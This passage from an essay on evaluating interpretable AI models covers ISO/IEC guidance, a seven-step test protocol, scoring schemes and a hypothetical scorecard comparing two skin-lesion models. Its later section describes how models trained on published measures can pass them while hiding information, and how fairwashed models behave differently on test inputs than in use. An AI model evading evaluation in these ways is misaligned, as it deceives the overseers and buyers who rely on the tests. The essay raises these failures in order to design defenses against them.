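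TS 6254, a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025), covers explainability. Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on when to use them. It devotes about two pages to evaluating explanations. The specification can help a developer choose a test, but it isn't a test that a model can pass or fail.

The definitions in ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft are looser than NIST's principle. They let an explanation give a "justification", meaning information sufficient to choose a decision, whether or not that information affected the system's own process. A lender could then cite the applicant's low income to explain a rejection even if the model had used gender, as long as low income would have been sufficient reason to reject.

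The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. An explanation that cites postcode can match nearly every decision of a model that uses race. Phillips and colleagues warn of this problem, citing research that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still mislead users. Other organisations, such as IEEE, write AI standards, so these two documents do not settle whether a required test exists anywhere.

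### A protocol in seven steps

A usable protocol could combine the strengths of these proposals. It should test faithfulness before plausibility, so that truthful explanations of a flawed model aren't rejected early for seeming implausible. Experiments with people come late because they cost the most.

| Step | Result that counts against the model |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the user | No possible result would refute the claim |
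| 2. Match an ordinary model | The ordinary model with its best post-hoc explanation does as well in steps 4 to 6 |
| 3. Report task scores | Accuracy is too low for the intended use, or falls sharply without a side channel |
| 4. Test faithfulness and leakage | Edits do not have the effects that the explanation predicts, or random concepts work nearly as well |
| 5. Rate a random sample with a corrected judge | The share of acceptable explanations could be below the minimum, or mismatched explanations score as well |
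| 6. Give people the real task | People overrule fewer of the model's wrong outputs with explanations than without them |
| 7. Publish distributions, seeds and failures | Some training runs fail the earlier steps, or the developer withholds runs |

The protocol would first require developers to make a claim that could be refuted, unlike "our model is transparent". For example, the developer of a concept bottleneck model that identifies bird species could claim that changing any concept changes the species scores by the amount the model displays, and that novice birders who see the concepts will overrule at least half of the model's wrong outputs. The first part concerns faithfulness and the second usefulness, so a model can pass one and fail the other.

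The claim should also distinguish the proposed explanation from others that fit the same data. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine form. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine. If all the doctors in the training text are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "man", and testing on similar text can't show which is right. The two explanations make different predictions for a sentence about a male teacher. If a developer records the prediction before running that sentence, the result can show that the proposed explanation is wrong.

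In step 2, the ordinary model should be trained on the same data as the interpretable model and match it in either computation or task loss. In step 3, if the interpretable model has a side channel, the developer should report the model's task score with the channel on and off.

Barbiero and colleagues' results show why both scores matter. They trained four small interpretable language models and an ordinary one on the same simple stories, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A strict CBM had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model. Their own design, which adds a residual to the concepts, closed most of that gap. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. But with the residual switched off, their model's perplexity was about as high as the strict CBM's, so most of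 the improvement came from the part of the model that the concepts do not explain.

Task scoring should also cover inputs from outside the model's stated domain. A bird classifier that confidently identifies an apple as a tanager fails NIST's knowledge limits principle, even if it classifies birds accurately.

**Step 4: faithfulness and leakage.** The evaluator edits concepts, measures leakage and retrains the model with random or irrelevant concepts under the same limit on their number. For a model with a residual, Barbiero and colleagues add a useful condition, which they call consistency:

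f(c′, z) − f(c, z) = F(c′) − F(c)

Here *f* is the full model, *F* is the part that uses only concepts, *z* is the input, and an edit changes the concept values from *c* to *c*′. Under this condition, an edit has the same effect whether the residual is on or off. In their experiment, edits to a model with an unrestricted residual had about a third of the effect they had in the strict CBM, because the residual absorbed the rest. In their own design, the effect was about twice as large as with the unrestricted residual, and switching the residual off did not change it.

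They also suggest a simple check of concept values, which is that making an image redder should raise its value for "red". They tried this on three vision-language models of the kind developers use to label training images for CBMs, using pictures of handwritten digits in increasingly strong red. All three models' rankings deviated considerably from the true order. When asked which of two images was redder, two of the models sometimes changed their answer after the images were swapped. For the model with the most errors, the researchers recovered the correct order by matching each image to the most similar one in a sorted set of examples, so the model had evidently captured the colour but reported it badly. Training a CBM on such labels could build these errors into every concept.

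In a removal test on a prototype network, the tester has to hide every patch that closely matches the prototype. Nauta and Seifert point out that a prototype of a car tyre will still match another tyre if the tester hides only one of the four.

In step 5, the model should pass only if the lower end of the margin of error on the judge's corrected estimate meets the minimum. In the invented concept-name example, the corrected estimate was 67.3% with a margin of 3.8 points. If the minimum were 65%, the true share could still be 63.5%, so the evaluator would need more human ratings before passing the model. The judge should also rate explanations from other inputs as a control.

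Step 6 is a human task with three groups. One sees the interpretable model's outputs with its explanations, another sees the same outputs alone, and the third sees the ordinary model's outputs with post-hoc explanations. The evaluator records separately how often people follow correct outputs and how often they overrule wrong ones.

The second rate is expensive to measure because good models are rarely wrong. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of mistakes that participants overrule takes about 350 independent answers per group, all on wrong outputs. If the evaluator picks inputs at random, each group has to give 1,750 answers to produce those 350 when the model is 80% accurate, and 7,000 when it is 95% accurate. The evaluator can save money by choosing more inputs that the model gets wrong. But participants may then notice that the model often fails and become more suspicious than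 real users would be, so the study should report the proportion of wrong outputs it used.

**Step 7: publication.** Training starts from random values set by a number called a seed, and two seeds can produce models with similar accuracy but different explanations. Nauta and Seifert recommend measuring how much explanations vary between seeds. The developer should choose the number of training runs in advance and publish results for all of them. If a score has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the best of ten will be about 4.6 points above the average by luck alone.

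Averages can also hide a cluster of bad cases. A CBM whose edits have the predicted effect 95% of the time may fail almost entirely on one group of similar species, and a birder who studies those species needs to know that. Zhou, Huang and Li therefore ask for full distributions and separate results under different conditions. If a paper shows examples, they want it to explain how the researchers chose them and how typical they are.

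### One score or several

After seven steps, a buyer has perhaps a dozen numbers for each model. Combining them into one score produces a ranking that anyone can read, and developers compete harder when they are ranked. It also prevents each company from advertising only the measure on which it leads. Buyers have to weigh the models' qualities against each other anyway, and a formula at least makes the weights public.

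The trouble is that strengths can compensate for a fatal weakness. Suppose an evaluator scores two models from 0 to 1 on accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility:

| | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Model Q | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Model P ranks first by average score, although its explanations are mostly false. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores, gives low values more weight and puts Q first. But if P's faithfulness rose to just 0.40, its geometric mean would be 0.70 and it would rank first again.

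The numbers also have no common unit, so a faithfulness score of 0.80 from an editing test is not equivalent to an accuracy of 80%. Rescaling either one can reverse the ranking.

Minimum thresholds prevent a high score on one measure from making up for a low score on another. If the minimum for faithfulness is 0.70, P fails no matter how accurate or convincing it is. The evaluator then publishes all the scores of the models that pass. Nauta and colleagues also favour assessing interpretability on several dimensions over giving a single verdict.

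Thresholds have drawbacks too. A model that scores 0.69 fails and one that scores 0.71 passes, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and developers have little reason to improve a score that is already above the line. Where to set each threshold also depends partly on how much harm is acceptable, which can't be determined by experiment. These seem like smaller problems than rewarding P, and a published profile reduces them because readers can see how close each model came to the thresholds.

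### A scorecard for two skin models

Suppose a hospital is considering two CBMs that classify photographs of skin as suspicious or harmless. The hybrid model has a side channel and the strict model does not. Dermatologists will use the chosen model in the clinic. The hospital's safety auditor checks whether such models rely on things they shouldn't, like the ruler doctors often place next to a suspicious mole. All the figures are invented.

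| Measure | Hybrid | Strict | Minimum for the clinic | Minimum for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model alone | 90% | 82% | 80% | 75% |
| Share of the score from named concepts | 55% | 100% | None | 95% |
| Edits with the predicted effect | 97% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Acceptable concept names, after correction | 88% | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| Right outputs that doctors follow | 95% | 95% | 90% | None |
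| Wrong outputs that doctors overrule (without explanations) | 60% (50%) | 65% (50%) | No lower than without | None |
| Planted flaws that auditors find | 6 of 20 | 17 of 20 | None | 15 of 20 |

Both models pass the clinic's minimums, so the hospital can choose the one that leads to better decisions by doctors. With the hybrid model, doctors are right in 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5% of cases. With the strict model, they are right in 0.82 × 95% + 0.18 × 65% = 89.6%. Doctors make 19 more correct decisions per 1,000 patients with the hybrid model, even though they catch a larger share of the strict model's mistakes.

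The auditor has to choose the strict model because the hybrid model's named concepts account for only 55% of its score, and the auditors in the test missed 14 of its 20 planted flaws. If the hybrid model relied on rulers, that information could pass through the side channel without appearing in any explanation.

A single score would hide this reversal. The plain average of the first four rows is 82.5% for the hybrid model and 91.3% for the strict one, so a clinic choosing by that average would buy the strict model, even though its doctors make more mistakes with it.

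The two purposes overlap, however. If the hybrid model does rely on rulers, its 90% accuracy may drop in a clinic where nobody uses them. The hospital could reasonably require any model to pass the audit first, in which case it would buy the strict one. It could also use the hybrid model and regularly test its accuracy on new photographs. The hospital has to make that decision itself, but the scorecard shows what it would gain and lose.

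### Training towards the test

Once a measure is public, a developer can add it to the training objective:

training loss = task error + μ × (1 − published measure)

The number μ sets how much the measure counts in training. Training a model on the measure can be legitimate. Nauta and colleagues consider it the most promising use of explanation measures, since it could produce models that are both accurate and easy to explain. Barbiero and colleagues designed their formulas to serve as both measures and training objectives.

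Training a model to improve a measure can raise its score without improving the quality the measure stands for. For instance, if a leakage measure detects only linear relationships, a model can score well while encoding the same information nonlinearly. In Barbiero and colleagues' controlled experiments, requirements enforced through the training loss held only approximately, and only on data like the training data, while requirements built into the architecture also held on unfamiliar data. An evaluator who tests only on familiar data could miss this difference.

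Some developers may also deceive evaluators. The fairwashed lending models behaved differently on the artificial inputs that explanation methods use, and a developer could similarly train a model to recognise a published set of test images and behave differently on them.

To test whether a concept leaks other information, the evaluator would label the test images with attributes that the developer doesn't know about, such as the type of camera or the habitat behind a bird. If the model's value for "curved beak" predicts the habitat better than the true shape of the beak does, the concept is leaking information about the habitat. Keeping the attributes secret prevents the developer from training the model to pass these specific tests.

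The evaluator can also keep secret which of the model's own concepts will face the test. If a share *q* of the concepts are bad, a random sample of *n* contains at least one bad concept with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A standard protocol would need to test a random sample of a model's concepts rather than a published list, so that developers can't gain an advantage by improving only the listed concepts. If 5% of the concepts are bad, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

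An evaluator can test an explanation by planting a flaw and checking whether the explanation reveals it. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment in which researchers added a yellow square to images and checked whether the prototypes showed it. An evaluator could add such a square to most training photographs of cardinals and train the developer's design on them. If accuracy then falls when the square is removed, the model relies on the square, and the explanation should mention it.

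A strict concept bottleneck model with no concept for the planted yellow square cannot name it. If the model uses the square anyway, the test has shown that information about it leaked into a concept with another name. The evaluator should vary the flaws, because a developer who expects yellow squares can add a concept for them. Real flaws are also usually subtler than a square, so finding every planted flaw doesn't guarantee finding the real ones. Training a flawed copy of a large language model from scratch costs too much, so the evaluator would have to plant the flaw in a smaller version or through a short period of extra training.

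Hidden tests only work if someone other than the developer runs them. Outside evaluators can also verify that the explanations come from the model, which CBX-Bench cannot do because developers submit their own explanations. These evaluators need access to read and edit the concept values, because most of step 4 is impossible with the outputs alone.

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, which allowed Barbiero and colleagues to measure how many named concepts its next-token predictions depend on. They used a score that is 0 if a chosen set of concepts accounts for everything that affects the prediction and 1 if it accounts for none of it. With about 500 concepts, the score fell below 0.1, so they conclude that predictions depend almost entirely on 1.5% of the named concepts. But they left the 101,196 unnamed concepts out of the calculation, so their result indicates how concentrated the named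 part is, not how much the complete model relies on it.

Outside evaluation also has weaknesses. An evaluator who depends on developers for income has a reason to be lenient, and developers learn a little about the hidden test from every score they receive. A developer who can submit a hundred versions can keep the changes that raise the score and gradually fit the model to the undisclosed concepts. To limit this, the evaluator can cap the number of submissions, report only a pass or a fail until the final round, and replace part of the test each year. Replacing it means paying for new labels and human ratings, so the protocol needs ongoing funding.
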